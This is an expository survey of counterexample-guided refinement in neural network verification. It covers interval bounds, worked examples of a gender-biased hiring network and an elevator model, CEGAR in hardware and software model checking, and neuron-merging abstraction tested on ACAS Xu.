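# Counterexample-guided refinement of input regions in neural network verification

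## Networks, input regions and what a verifier returns

Neural network verification aims to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as intended on a whole set of inputs, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. If it cannot settle the question for the whole set, it can split the set and try again on the pieces. Counterexample-guided refinement uses points where the property fails, or appears to fail, to decide how to refine the analysis. The idea comes from model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software, where counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) appeared in 2000. CEGAR is a loop that simplifies a system, checks the simplified version, tests any counterexample on the real system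 and refines the simplification where the two disagree.

Researchers later applied the idea to the robustness of neural networks, the requirement that small changes to an input do not change the decision. They then applied it to fairness, the requirement that attributes such as gender or race do not affect the decision. Some fairness verifiers return more than a yes or no and measure how much of the input space is provably fair.

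### A ReLU network as a function

A feed-forward network is a composition of layers. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, so that the layer maps an input x to f(Ax + b). A ReLU network uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The last layer usually has no activation function. Because ReLU consists of two linear pieces, the whole network is also piecewise linear, and its pieces meet where the input to some neuron crosses 0. Bollig gives a small example with three hidden neurons, in which ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) equals the maximum of x₁ and x₂.

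A classifier also needs a rule that turns the network's output numbers into a decision. The rule usually picks the class with the largest output if there are several, and compares the output with a threshold if there is only one.

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, a method for certifying and measuring fairness, use a hiring network small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs are an interview score s from 1 to 5, gender g (0 for female, 1 for male) and years of experience e from 0 to 5, all whole numbers. It has two hidden neurons:

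h1 = ReLU(2s + 1.2e + 0.5g)

h2 = ReLU(−0.2s + 0.4e + 0.7g)

output = 0.2·h1 − h2

The applicant is hired if the output is above 0. For a woman with score 1 and three years of experience, h1 is 5.6 and h2 is 1.0, so the output is 1.12 − 1.0 = 0.12 and she gets the job. For a man with the same score and experience, h1 is 6.1 and h2 is 1.7, so the output is 1.22 − 1.7 = −0.48 and he does not get the job.

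### Robustness and individual fairness

A region is a set of inputs that the verifier examines together. It is usually a box, with an interval for each attribute, such as s in [1, 5] and e in [0, 5]. The property requires the output to satisfy a given condition for every input in the region, and a counterexample is an input in the region whose output fails the condition. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, write the condition as m(x) > 0, where the margin m is a linear combination of the network's outputs. For the property "everyone in this region gets hired", the margin of the hiring network is its output. The verifier has to decide whether the smallest margin in the box is positive.

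Local robustness fits this form directly. A classifier f is robust at an input x, for a small constant δ, if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance δ of x. If distance means the largest change in any single attribute, these x′ fill a box centred on x. The verifier can compute f(x) beforehand, so it only has to check that every input in the box receives that known decision, which is a statement about one run of the network.

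Individual fairness, as used here, requires that changing only protected attributes never changes the decision. Kim and colleagues define it over the whole input domain X, so that f(x) must equal f(x′) whenever two inputs x and x′ in X agree on every unprotected attribute. A violation is therefore a pair of inputs, called a discriminatory pair, such as the woman and the man with score 1 and three years of experience. A company might reasonably hire both or reject both, so the fault is visible only when the two decisions are compared.

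A robustness verifier with a very large δ cannot replace a fairness check because, as Kim and colleagues point out, it would require the same decision for every applicant in the domain. A hiring network that met this requirement would be useless. When both have five years of experience, the hiring network accepts the woman and the man at score 5 and rejects them at score 1. Both pairs are treated fairly, but a box containing all four applicants is not robust.

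A fairness guarantee meant to cover everyone must hold over the whole input space. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, distinguish local individual fairness, which concerns a single input or its surroundings, from global individual fairness, which covers every input. Global fairness implies local fairness, but not the reverse, so a verifier that checks fairness only around the people in a dataset has not proved that the network is fair to applicants outside it.

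Until recently, the field's shared tools made it awkward to verify properties that compare two runs of a network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) noted that the standard query format, VNN-LIB, could refer to only one network and could not express these properties without special tooling. Users worked around this by merging two copies of the network into one file, which prevented the verifier from sharing bounds between the copies. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony et al., 2026) describes a new version in which a query can declare a second network equal to the first, so the verifier can use bounds from one copy for the other.

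### The thirty pairs of the hiring network

The hiring network has 5 × 2 × 6 = 60 possible applicants, who form 30 pairs whose members differ only in gender. The table gives the output for the woman and then for the man in each pair. Bold marks the discriminatory pairs.

| | e = 0 | e = 1 | e = 2 | e = 3 | e = 4 | e = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | **0.40 / 0.00** | **0.44 / −0.16** | **0.28 / −0.32** | **0.12 / −0.48** | −0.04 / −0.64 | −0.20 / −0.80 |
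| s = 2 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 1.04 / 0.44 | 0.88 / 0.28 | 0.72 / 0.12 | **0.56 / −0.04** | **0.40 / −0.20** |
| s = 3 | 1.20 / 1.20 | 1.44 / 1.04 | 1.48 / 0.88 | 1.32 / 0.72 | 1.16 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.40 |
| s = 4 | 1.60 / 1.70 | 1.84 / 1.64 | 2.08 / 1.48 | 1.92 / 1.32 | 1.76 / 1.16 | 1.60 / 1.00 |
| s = 5 | 2.00 / 2.10 | 2.24 / 2.24 | 2.48 / 2.08 | 2.52 / 1.92 | 2.36 / 1.76 | 2.20 / 1.60 |

Six pairs are discriminatory, so the exact fairness score, the share of the input space on which changing gender cannot change the decision, is 24/30 = 80%. The discrimination comes from the weights. Wherever h2 is active for both applicants, being male adds 0.1 to the output through h1 and subtracts 0.7 through h2. The net loss of 0.6 is the same size as the effect of one interview point there. It changes the decision only for applicants near the threshold, so all six pairs have interview scores of 1 or 2.

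The score also depends on what counts as the input space. A box contains fractional values too, and if s and e could take any real value in the same ranges, fair inputs would cover 84.4% of the area.

### Proved, counterexample or unknown

A verifier returns one of three answers. "Proved" means that the property holds for every input in the region. A counterexample is a specific input, or for fairness a pair of inputs, on which the real network violates the property. "Unknown" means that the verifier reached neither result, for example because its bounds were too loose or it timed out. Much of the literature treats verification as a search for violations, so a query is satisfiable ("SAT") if a counterexample exists and unsatisfiable ("UNSAT") if the property holds. These terms come from SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula with arithmetic can be satisfied.

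A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Methods that replace the network with a simplified model that allows all of the network's behaviours and more are sound, because any property that holds for all the model's behaviours also holds for the network's. However, they lose completeness. *FAME* (2026), a work on explaining network decisions, describes how this over-approximation can leave the bounds too loose to prove a true property, so the verifier returns "don't know".

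Complete verification of ReLU networks is possible in principle. Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide any property expressible in linear arithmetic over such networks, including robustness and fairness. However, *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, like the hiring network. Unless P = NP, every complete verifier will need more than polynomial time on some networks.

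Even a definite answer about fairness can give a user little information. A single discriminatory pair falsifies a network, whether it is the only one or one of millions, which is the reason for computing a fairness score. One study of 25 classifiers, which Zhang and Sun cite, found counterexamples for 19, left 6 undecided and proved none fair.

A verifier can return wrong answers even if its method is sound on paper, and the annual competition for neural network verifiers penalizes them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give the scoring rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*: a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found 1,182 violations in the main track, with one answer that was wrong or lacked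 its counterexample. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94 such answers.

Counterexamples are easier to trust, because anyone can run the network on them. But near the threshold, rounding can change the decision. Many verifiers reason about real numbers, while computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. In the hiring network, a man with score 1 and no experience has h1 = 2.5 and h2 = 0.5, so the output is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Because the output is not above 0, he is rejected, while the corresponding woman is hired. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.7 − 0.2 comes out slightly below 0.5, so the output becomes about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ and he is hired. In 32-bit arithmetic with rounding after every step, the output is exactly 0 again. The pair is discriminatory or fair depending on the number format, and the fairness score is 80% or 83.3%. In exact arithmetic, a test that accepts only strictly positive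 or strictly negative outputs can never settle this pair, however small the region around it.

The competition's organisers faced the same problem. Since 2026 they have run each submitted counterexample in a fixed software environment, and only an exact violation there can count against another tool's proof. A counterexample whose output misses by at most 10⁻⁴ still earns full points. VNN-LIB 2.0, by Roy and colleagues, instead lets users declare the numbers in a query to be real and so explicitly accept that rounding may make the result unsound.

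### Bounding the output over a region

Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to reason about a whole box of inputs. It replaces each number in the computation with a lower and an upper bound and carries these bounds through the layers. The result always contains the true range of outputs, but it can be much too wide because the method does not track that different neurons depend on the same input. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with f(x) = 2x − x for x in [0, 1]. The true range is [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2], as if x could be 0 in one term and 1 in the other.

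Wang and colleagues address this in their verifier, ReluVal, with symbolic interval analysis. It bounds each neuron from below and above with two linear expressions in the inputs, rather than two numbers. In the example, the expressions 2x and −x add up to x, which removes the error. On the networks they tested, symbolic intervals cut the overestimation by 85.67%.

If a neuron's input is positive throughout the region, ReLU leaves the linear expressions unchanged. If the input is negative throughout, the output is 0. If the input can have either sign, the neuron is called unstable. No single linear expression describes an unstable neuron's output over the whole region, so the analysis must approximate it.

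For women (g = 0) in the hiring network, the input of h1 lies in [2, 16] over the full box, so h1 is stable. The input of h2, −0.2s + 0.4e, lies in [−1, 1.8], so h2 is unstable. ReluVal's rule replaces this expression with the constant bounds 0 ≤ h2 ≤ 1.8. The output 0.4s + 0.24e − h2 then lies in [−1.4, 3.2], which is no better than the range from plain intervals.

A gentler approximation, which Kim and colleagues take from *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), keeps the dependence on the inputs. Suppose the neuron's input z lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, and let λ = u/(u − l). Then

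λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l),

and the neuron's output lies between two parallel lines. The vertical distance between them is −lu/(u − l), which for h2 is 1.8/2.8, or about 0.64. With these bounds the output of the whole network lies in [−0.2, 2.64]. The true range is [−0.2, 2.6].

This is close, but the lower bound is still negative. Cutting the box in half at e = 2.5 changes the picture:

| Method, for g = 0 | Full box | e in [0, 2.5] | e in [2.5, 5] |
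|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [−1.4, 3.2] | [−0.4, 2.6] | [−0.8, 3.2] |
| Symbolic, constants at unstable ReLUs | [−1.4, 3.2] | [−0.4, 2.6] | [−0.2, 2.6] |
| Symbolic, sloping lines at unstable ReLUs | [−0.2, 2.64] | [0.04, 2.6] | [−0.2, 2.6] |
| True range | [−0.2, 2.6] | [0.2, 2.6] | [−0.2, 2.6] |

In the upper half, the input of h2 is never negative, so the neuron is stable and both symbolic methods are exact. In the lower half, h2 remains unstable, but its input lies in [−1, 0.8] and the distance between the lines falls to 0.44, which is just small enough to prove that every woman with at most two and a half years of experience gets hired. A smaller region loses less precision because fewer neurons have inputs that can change sign, and those inputs have narrower ranges.

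The method with constants fails to prove this. Its lower bound for e in [0, 2.5] is 0.4s + 0.24e − 0.8. At s = 1, e = 0, this bound is −0.4, but the real network outputs 0.4. The point is a spurious counterexample, meaning that it violates the property in the simplified model but not in the real system.

The obstacle is different in the half with more experience. The bounds there are exact but still include 0, because some of these women are hired and others are not, so a tighter approximation cannot help. A rejected woman is a real counterexample to the property "everyone in this region gets hired", so that property is false. She does not settle whether the network is fair, because her male counterpart may be rejected too, and the verifier has to keep splitting the region until the decisions within each piece are uniform.

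Wang and colleagues prove that splitting the input box finely enough makes the overestimation of the output range as small as desired. If each attribute's interval is cut into N equal parts, the overestimation is at most 2L·w/N, where w is the width of the original box and L limits how fast the interval bounds can widen with the input. Doubling N halves this limit but also doubles the number of boxes once for each attribute. With ten parts per attribute, the two unprotected attributes of the hiring network produce 100 boxes, and a network with ten such attributes produces ten billion.

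## Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement in model checking

Model checking faced a similar exponential growth, known as the state explosion problem, long before neural network verification did. A model checker represents a system, such as a circuit, as a graph of states. Each state assigns a value to every variable of the system, and transitions lead from it to the states that can follow. The checker searches the graph for behaviour that violates a specification. A circuit with n one-bit latches can have 2ⁿ states, so 500 latches allow about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

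Symbolic model checking eases the problem by working with sets of states instead of listing states one by one. It represents each set as a Boolean function and stores the function as a compact graph called a binary decision diagram (BDD). Ken McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, had this idea in 1987 and verified systems with more than 10²⁰ states. Later improvements raised the figure beyond 10¹²⁰, but many industrial designs were still too large to check directly, and engineers had to simplify them by hand first. In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated the simplification in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* and used spurious counterexamples to correct it. They published a longer version with full proofs, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, in 2003.

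### Existential abstraction

An abstraction groups the states of the real system, called concrete states, into fewer abstract states. In existential abstraction, an abstract state is initial if any of its members is initial. Abstract state A has a transition to abstract state B if some member of A has a transition to some member of B.

A lift with six states illustrates the effect. It starts in state 1 or 2 and should never move with its door open.

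| State | Meaning | Can be followed by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | waiting downstairs | 3 |
| 2 | waiting upstairs | 3 |
| 3 | moving, door locked | 1, 2 |
| 4 | moving, door unlocked | 6 |
| 5 | moving, lock half engaged | 4 |
| 6 | moving, door open | 6 |

The lift is safe, because states 1, 2 and 3 lead only to one another. An abstraction that ignores the floor and the lock has three abstract states: Waiting = {1, 2}, Moving = {3, 4, 5} and Open = {6}. Waiting leads to Moving. Moving leads back to Waiting (through 3), to itself (through 5) and to Open (through 4).

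Every step of the real lift has a counterpart in the abstraction, so every real run corresponds to an abstract path. If no abstract path reached Open, no real run could reach state 6, and a proof on the abstraction would hold for the lift. But an abstract path may not correspond to any real run. The abstract path Waiting, Moving, Open is a spurious counterexample because it combines the real step from 1 to 3 with the real step from 4 to 6, and the lift cannot get from 3 to 4.

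Clarke and colleagues prove that a specification that holds in the abstraction also holds in the original system if two conditions are met. First, the specification must be about all paths, as "the lift never moves with its door open" is. The theorem doesn't cover a specification that some path exists, because the path that satisfies it in the abstraction may be spurious too. Second, the abstraction must separate states that differ on a condition in the specification, so state 6 needs its own abstract state. Interval bounds on a neural network are reliable in the same one-sided way, since a property proved with them holds for the network, but a violation they allow may be spurious.

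### From the first abstraction to the split

The method starts by building an abstraction from the text of the program that describes the system. It collects the conditions in the program's branches and in the specification, and groups states for which every condition has the same truth value. In one example, two variables x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the program tests whether x = y, x < y and y = 2. The nine pairs of values fall into five groups. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), for instance, share a group because each test gives the same result for both.

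The method then runs an ordinary model checker on the abstraction. If the specification holds there, it stops with a proof. If not, the checker returns an abstract counterexample. For the lift, this is the path Waiting, Moving, Open.

The method then replays this path on the real system. Let S₁ be the set of initial states in the first abstract state on the path. Each later set Sᵢ contains the members of the i-th abstract state that the system can reach in one step from Sᵢ₋₁. If none of the sets is empty, the system has a real run along the path and the method reports a genuine violation. For the lift, S₁ = {1, 2}, S₂ = {3} and S₃ is empty, because state 3 cannot lead to state 6. The replay follows all matching runs at once, so it cannot miss a real counterexample by starting from the wrong concrete state.

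The replay of the lift got as far as Moving, which makes Moving the failure state, the abstract state to split. Clarke and colleagues sort its members into three kinds:

- *Dead-end states* are those that the replay reached. They have no transition to the next abstract state on the path. In the lift, this is state 3.
- *Bad states* have a transition to the next abstract state, but the replay did not reach them. In the lift, this is state 4.
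- *Irrelevant states* are neither. In the lift, this is state 5.

The spurious path exists only because the abstraction groups dead-end states with bad states, so the split must separate them. The irrelevant states may go to either side, but the choice can affect later rounds. If the method splits Moving into {3} and {4, 5}, no transition leads from Waiting or {3} into {4, 5}, and the next check proves the lift safe with four abstract states. If it splits Moving into {3, 5} and {4} instead, the step from 5 to 4 creates a new spurious path: Waiting, {3, 5}, {4}, Open. The method then has to separate 3 from 5 and ends with five abstract states.

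Some specifications fail only on infinite runs. A traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow satisfies the requirement that it always becomes red again. If the abstraction merges green and yellow into a single state, "go", that state has a transition to itself, and the checker returns the endless path red, go, go, and so on. Replaying this path on the real system cannot go on forever, and Clarke and colleagues show that waiting for the replay to repeat itself could take exponentially many rounds. They prove that it is enough to go round the loop one more time than the number of concrete states in the loop's smallest abstract state. A run that gets this far must have visited some concrete state twice, so the real system contains a loop too. "Go" contains two concrete states, so three passes suffice. The replay moves from red to green to yellow and then fails, because yellow leads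 only to red. The counterexample is spurious, and the method separates green from yellow.

### Finding a small refinement

There are usually several ways to separate the dead-end states from the bad ones. The best refinement adds the fewest abstract states, since a smaller abstraction is easier to check. Finding it is difficult because the method divides the values of each variable (or cluster of related variables) into groups instead of sorting concrete states individually, and every such division applies across the whole abstract state.

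In an example by Clarke and colleagues, a failure state covers the values 3, 4 and 5 of one variable and 7, 8 and 9 of another, giving nine concrete states. One valid refinement splits the first variable into {3, 4} and {5} and the second into three single values, which produces six pieces. Another splits the first into {3} and {4, 5} and the second into {7, 9} and {8}, which produces only four. Boxes with one interval for each attribute could not represent the second refinement, because 7 and 9 are not neighbours.

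Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest refinement is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from the irrelevant states. Two columns of the grid can stay together unless some row has a dead-end state in one column and a bad state in the other. An irrelevant state conflicts with neither kind, so column A may be compatible with B, and B with C, even though A conflicts with C. To prove hardness, they turn any graph into a grid with one column for each vertex, in which a set of columns can stay together exactly when the corresponding vertices are all connected to one another. An algorithm that always found the fewest groups of columns could therefore divide any graph into the fewest fully connected groups, which is an NP-hard problem. They also argue, without a full proof, that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a good approximation of the smallest size unless P = NP.

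If there are no irrelevant states, the PolyRefine algorithm finds the unique coarsest refinement in polynomial time. It compares every pair of values of a variable and separates them if, for some setting of the other variables, one gives a dead-end state and the other a bad state. The practical method treats all irrelevant states as bad and runs PolyRefine. This can produce more pieces than necessary, but it always removes the spurious counterexample. In the lift example, it produces the better of the two splits, which separates {3} from {4, 5}.

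The method always stops on a finite system, because every refinement increases the number of abstract states and each abstract state contains at least one concrete state. In the worst case, the abstraction becomes identical to the real system, where no counterexample can be spurious. The method is therefore complete for specifications whose violations always take the form of a path or a loop. The lift allows at most three splits, from three abstract states to six. For a circuit with 500 latches, however, the limit is far too large to reach in practice, so the method is useful only if it finishes long before then.

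### Experiments on hardware

Computing the exact existential abstraction of a large circuit can require too much computation, so Clarke and colleagues let their tool abstract the transition rules of some variable clusters separately and combine the results. The combined model may have transitions that the exact abstraction lacks. Proofs remain valid because extra behaviour can only make a specification for all paths harder to satisfy, but there may be more spurious counterexamples.

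They built the method into the model checker NuSMV and compared it with a version of NuSMV that used only cone of influence reduction, a standard technique that removes variables with no effect on the specification. The table gives the factors, calculated from their measurements, by which the new method reduced the running time and the additional memory for the checking phase. The last three designs came from the chip-design company Synopsys.

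| Design | Boolean variables | Reduction in time | Reduction in checking memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| gigamax | 16 | 1.5× | 2.2× |
| guidance | 55 | 1.2× | 2.9× |
| waterpress | 21 | 1.6× | 39× |
| PCI bus | 89 | 4.3× | 2.6× |
| ind1 | 72 | 11× | 4.0× |
| ind2 | 101 | 15× | 3.5× |
| ind3 | 190 | 41× | 6.5× |

The speed-up was small on the small designs and largest on the largest one. The memory saving during checking exceeded a factor of ten on only one of the seven designs, although Clarke and colleagues describe it as an order of magnitude. On five designs, the tool needed more memory than plain NuSMV to build the transition relation before checking began.

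The hardest test was to check the transactions on the internal buses of a Fujitsu multimedia processor, described in about 61,500 lines of code. Leaving out three operational units reduced the design to about 4,000 registers, and Fujitsu's engineers then removed the parts that only carry data, which left about 500 latches. Two leading model checkers still failed on this version. The new tool abstracted 144 of its roughly 350 variables, needed three refinement steps and found a previously unknown bug. The result is impressive, but people had already done much of the simplification by hand.

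### Localization reduction

Robert Kurshan's localization reduction, described in a 1994 book, already learned from failed abstractions. It starts with the few components of a system closest to the specification in a graph of dependencies between variables, and lets all other variables take any value at any time. When a counterexample turns out to be spurious, the method restores the original behavior of some of those variables and tries again.

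Localization reduction either keeps a variable in full or frees it completely, whereas the method of Clarke and colleagues can also keep a variable in part. In the lift example, the initial abstraction leaves out the lock. Localization would restore all three lock positions and so separate states 3, 4 and 5, but the newer method only needs to distinguish "locked" from "not locked". The 2000 paper appeared at CAV, the conference on computer-aided verification, whose 2015 award went jointly to Kurshan, Ronald Hardin and Zvi Har'El and to the five inventors of CEGAR.

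### SLAM and lazy abstraction

Software is harder to check than a circuit because a program's state space may be infinite. *The SLAM Project* (Ball and Rajamani, 2002) describes a Microsoft tool that checks whether C programs follow the rules of an interface, such as the rule that a program must alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. The tool abstracts the C program into a Boolean program, which has the same branches and loops but only true-or-false variables. Each variable records whether a predicate about the original program, such as x = y, is true.

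One component of SLAM builds the Boolean program, and another searches it for a path that breaks the rule. A third tests whether the C program can follow that path. If it can, SLAM reports an error. If it cannot, the third component finds predicates that explain why, and the next Boolean program includes them. The test can also return "maybe" when its theorem prover cannot decide, and the user then has to step in.

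No algorithm can decide for every C program whether it reaches an error, so SLAM might refine forever. In practice it finished within 20 rounds on every Windows XP device driver that Ball and Rajamani tried. It could analyse programs of around 10,000 lines in between a few minutes and half an hour. Its proofs make the simplifying assumption that adding a number to a pointer never makes it refer to a different object.

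SLAM rebuilds and rechecks the whole abstraction in every round, even if most of it was already precise enough. The tool BLAST, described in *Lazy Abstraction* (Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, 2002), avoids this repetition. It explores the program as a tree and can track different predicates in different branches. When a branch reaches an error, BLAST works backwards along the path and calculates which program states at each point would lead to the error by the remaining steps. It stops at the first point where the forward search had ruled out all of these states. This point is called the pivot, and BLAST refines the tree only from there on.

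In one example, BLAST checks a program with a loop that acquires a lock and copies the variable `new` into `old`. The loop may then release the lock and add 1 to `new`. When the two variables are equal, the program leaves the loop and then releases the lock. At first BLAST tracks only whether the program holds the lock. It finds a path on which the program releases the lock inside the loop, leaves the loop and wrongly releases the lock again. Working backwards, it finds that this path requires `new + 1 = new` when `new` is copied. BLAST extracts the predicate `new = old` from the proof that this is impossible. It adds this predicate below the pivot and finds no further error there. A separate branch of the program needs a different predicate, which BLAST can add without repeating the work on the loop.

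Henzinger and colleagues ran BLAST on six programs, mostly Windows and Linux drivers, and each run took less than six seconds. A floppy-disk driver of 6,473 lines needed five predicates. A simplified serial driver of 370 lines needed 28, but never more than 18 at one point in the tree. On three of the six programs, all the predicates were active together at some point, so keeping them local saved little. The published results include no run without lazy refinement, so they do not show how much time it saved.

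The finite termination argument no longer applies to such programs. Henzinger and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether some finite set of predicates is enough to prove a program safe. They also give a small program on which BLAST repeats the same refinement forever if it keeps the old subtree below the pivot, but finishes if it discards and rebuilds that subtree.

Beyer, Löwe and Wendler (2015) call CEGAR a standard technique in *Sliced Path Prefixes*, but note that existing tools did not choose systematically among the refinements that a single spurious path allows. Their method generates several refinements for the tool to choose from.

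### From paths and states to inputs

A feed-forward network computes its output in a single pass and has no sequence of states to follow. A counterexample in the loop is therefore one input, or a pair of inputs when checking fairness, and testing it means running the network once or twice.

Running a candidate counterexample on the real network takes little computation, but it provides less guidance than replaying a path in model checking. A spurious path breaks at a particular abstract state, which must be split to separate its dead-end states from its bad states. If an input fails in the simplified model but passes on the real network, the bounds were too loose somewhere, but the result doesn't determine what to split. One response is to refine the simplified network by separating neurons that the abstraction had merged. Another is to split the input region, which requires choosing an attribute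 and a position.

A poorly chosen cut can leave the spurious counterexample in place. In the hiring network, constant bounds gave a lower bound of −0.4 in the region of women with at most two and a half years of experience, producing a spurious counterexample at score 1 and no experience. Halving the region by cutting the score range at 3 leaves that bound at −0.4, because the largest possible value of h2 in the low-score piece is still 0.8. Cutting experience at 1.25 also halves the region, but it reduces this value to 0.3 in the piece containing the counterexample. The lower bound for that piece rises to 0.1, which removes the counterexample. PolyRefine guarantees that each split eliminates the counterexample that prompted it, but halving a box carries no such guarantee.

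The guarantee of termination also depends on having a finite number of possible inputs. If the hiring network accepts only whole numbers, splitting ends at the latest when each region contains a single pair, which the verifier can check directly. If score and experience can take any real value, every box larger than a point can be split again. The limit on overestimation that Wang and colleagues proved only partly replaces this counting argument. Splitting into small enough boxes will prove a property if the true margin stays above some positive number throughout the region, but if the margin falls to exactly 0 anywhere, the splitting may never end.

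## Refining a simplified network: merged neurons and spurious counterexamples

The most direct way to apply CEGAR to a neural network is to run the same loop on a simplified network without splitting the input region.

### Boxes around the activation function

Pulina and Tacchella (2010) took this approach in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their network has only three hidden neurons and predicts the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of the arm's six joints. The position always lies between −0.35 and 0.35 metres in the training data, so they count any prediction outside this range as unsafe.

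The hidden neurons use the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Pulina and Tacchella cover the curve with boxes of width p. The curve's slope never exceeds 1/4, so the curve rises by at most p/4 within a box. In the simplified network, a neuron may output any value in the range covered by its input's box, and this range always includes the true value. A solver then searches for inputs that could take the network's output outside the permitted range.

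If it finds a small box of such inputs, the tool tests the midpoint on the real network. If the midpoint is safe, the tool divides p by 1.1 and starts again. The boxes shrink for all neurons at once, wherever the counterexample was, so Pulina and Tacchella call their method counterexample-triggered rather than counterexample-guided. This uniform refinement quickly becomes slow. For one easy property, the solver took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005.

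After 11 rounds, the tool proved that the predictions stay within ±0.575 metres. It found a real violation of the ±0.55 metre bound, even though the network's typical error was 2.4 centimetres.

Pulina and Tacchella also used spurious counterexamples to improve the network. They added one to the training data, with the correct position from a simulator, and retrained. The tool could then prove a range of ±0.4 metres, and repeating this with a second spurious counterexample reduced the range to ±0.355. When they added a random input instead, the best of ten retrained networks reached ±0.47 in the first round and ±0.4 in the second. But retraining produces a different network, and in some cases the tool could no longer prove bounds that had held before.

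### Merging neurons

Smaller boxes make the approximation of the activation functions more precise but leave the number of neurons unchanged. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, reduce that number by merging neurons. Their method proves that a network's single output never exceeds a limit, and adding a few neurons can convert many other properties into this form. The merged network must produce an output at least as large as the original's for every input, so if its output never exceeds the limit, neither does the original's.

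Merging neurons safely requires knowing how each one affects the output. A neuron is increasing if raising its value raises the output, and decreasing if raising its value lowers the output. In a deep network, one neuron can do both through different connections. The method therefore replaces it with copies that have the same incoming weights, and so the same value, and divides the outgoing connections among them. It first separates positive outgoing weights from negative ones. Then it works backwards from the output and separates connections to increasing neurons from connections to decreasing ones. This produces four classes and at most four copies of each neuron, and the network still computes the same function.

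Two neurons can merge if they belong to the same layer and the same class. On each incoming connection, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two weights if the neurons are increasing and the smaller if they are decreasing. Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two original weights.

If the values entering the neuron are nonnegative, as they always are after a ReLU layer, the larger incoming weights give a merged increasing neuron a value at least as large as either original. Adding the outgoing weights has the same effect as keeping both neurons and raising them to this value, so the output cannot fall. For decreasing neurons, the smaller incoming weights lower the value, which also cannot reduce the output. Merging as much as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

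The hiring network is already too small for this method. Its neuron h1 raises the output and h2 lowers it, so they belong to different classes and cannot merge. A network with three increasing neurons and inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 shows how a merge works:

n1 = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

n2 = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂)

n3 = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂)

output = 4·n1 + 4·n2 + 4·n3

The incoming weights come from an example by Elboher and colleagues. The original network's largest output is 28, at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. Suppose the verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 40. The largest incoming weights are 4 and −1, and the outgoing weights add up to 12, so merging all three neurons gives 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂). The merged network outputs 48 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, but this counterexample is spurious because the original network stays below 40 there.

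### Choosing which merge to undo

The method now uses the counterexample to decide which neuron to separate from the merged one. It scores each original neuron by taking the difference between its value and the merged neuron's value on the counterexample, then multiplying by the largest difference between their weights on any one incoming connection. The merged neuron has the value 4, and n1, n2 and n3 have the values 1, 4 and 2. The scores are 3 × 3 = 9 for n1, 0 for n2 and 2 × 2 = 4 for n3.

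The method therefore separates n1 and keeps n2 and n3 merged, which gives 4·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 8·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂). The largest output of this network is 36, which proves the property with two neurons instead of three.

Removing a spurious counterexample may take several splits. As in model checking, the method still terminates, because it does all its merging at the start and afterwards only splits, which at worst restores the original network. The procedure is sound and complete if the verifier that checks each network is sound and complete.

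### Results on collision avoidance

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's 45 networks each score five possible turning instructions. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, and splitting them into classes raises this to 1,200 before any merging. The baseline was Marabou, a complete verifier, which also checked the merged networks. Each query had a time limit of 20 hours.

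| Queries | Measure | Marabou alone | With merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two properties on each network (90) | Solved | 35 | 58 |
| | Median time where both succeeded | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| Local robustness (900) | Solved | 893 | 805 |
| | Median time where both succeeded | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

Merging gave a large speed-up when it worked, but with it the verifier answered 88 fewer of the robustness queries. On the 90 other queries, the networks on which the verifier reached an answer had 385 neurons on average, compared with 310 in the originals (including inputs and outputs). These larger networks were still faster to check, presumably because many neurons remained merged, so the number of neurons is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to check. For the robustness queries, the average was 104. These averages leave out the queries that timed out, where refinement may have gone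 much further.

Elboher and colleagues found that merging as many neurons as possible was almost always faster than stopping as soon as the merged network violated the property on some sample input, even though it could require more rounds of refinement. They had expected stopping early to help.

### When refinement undoes too much

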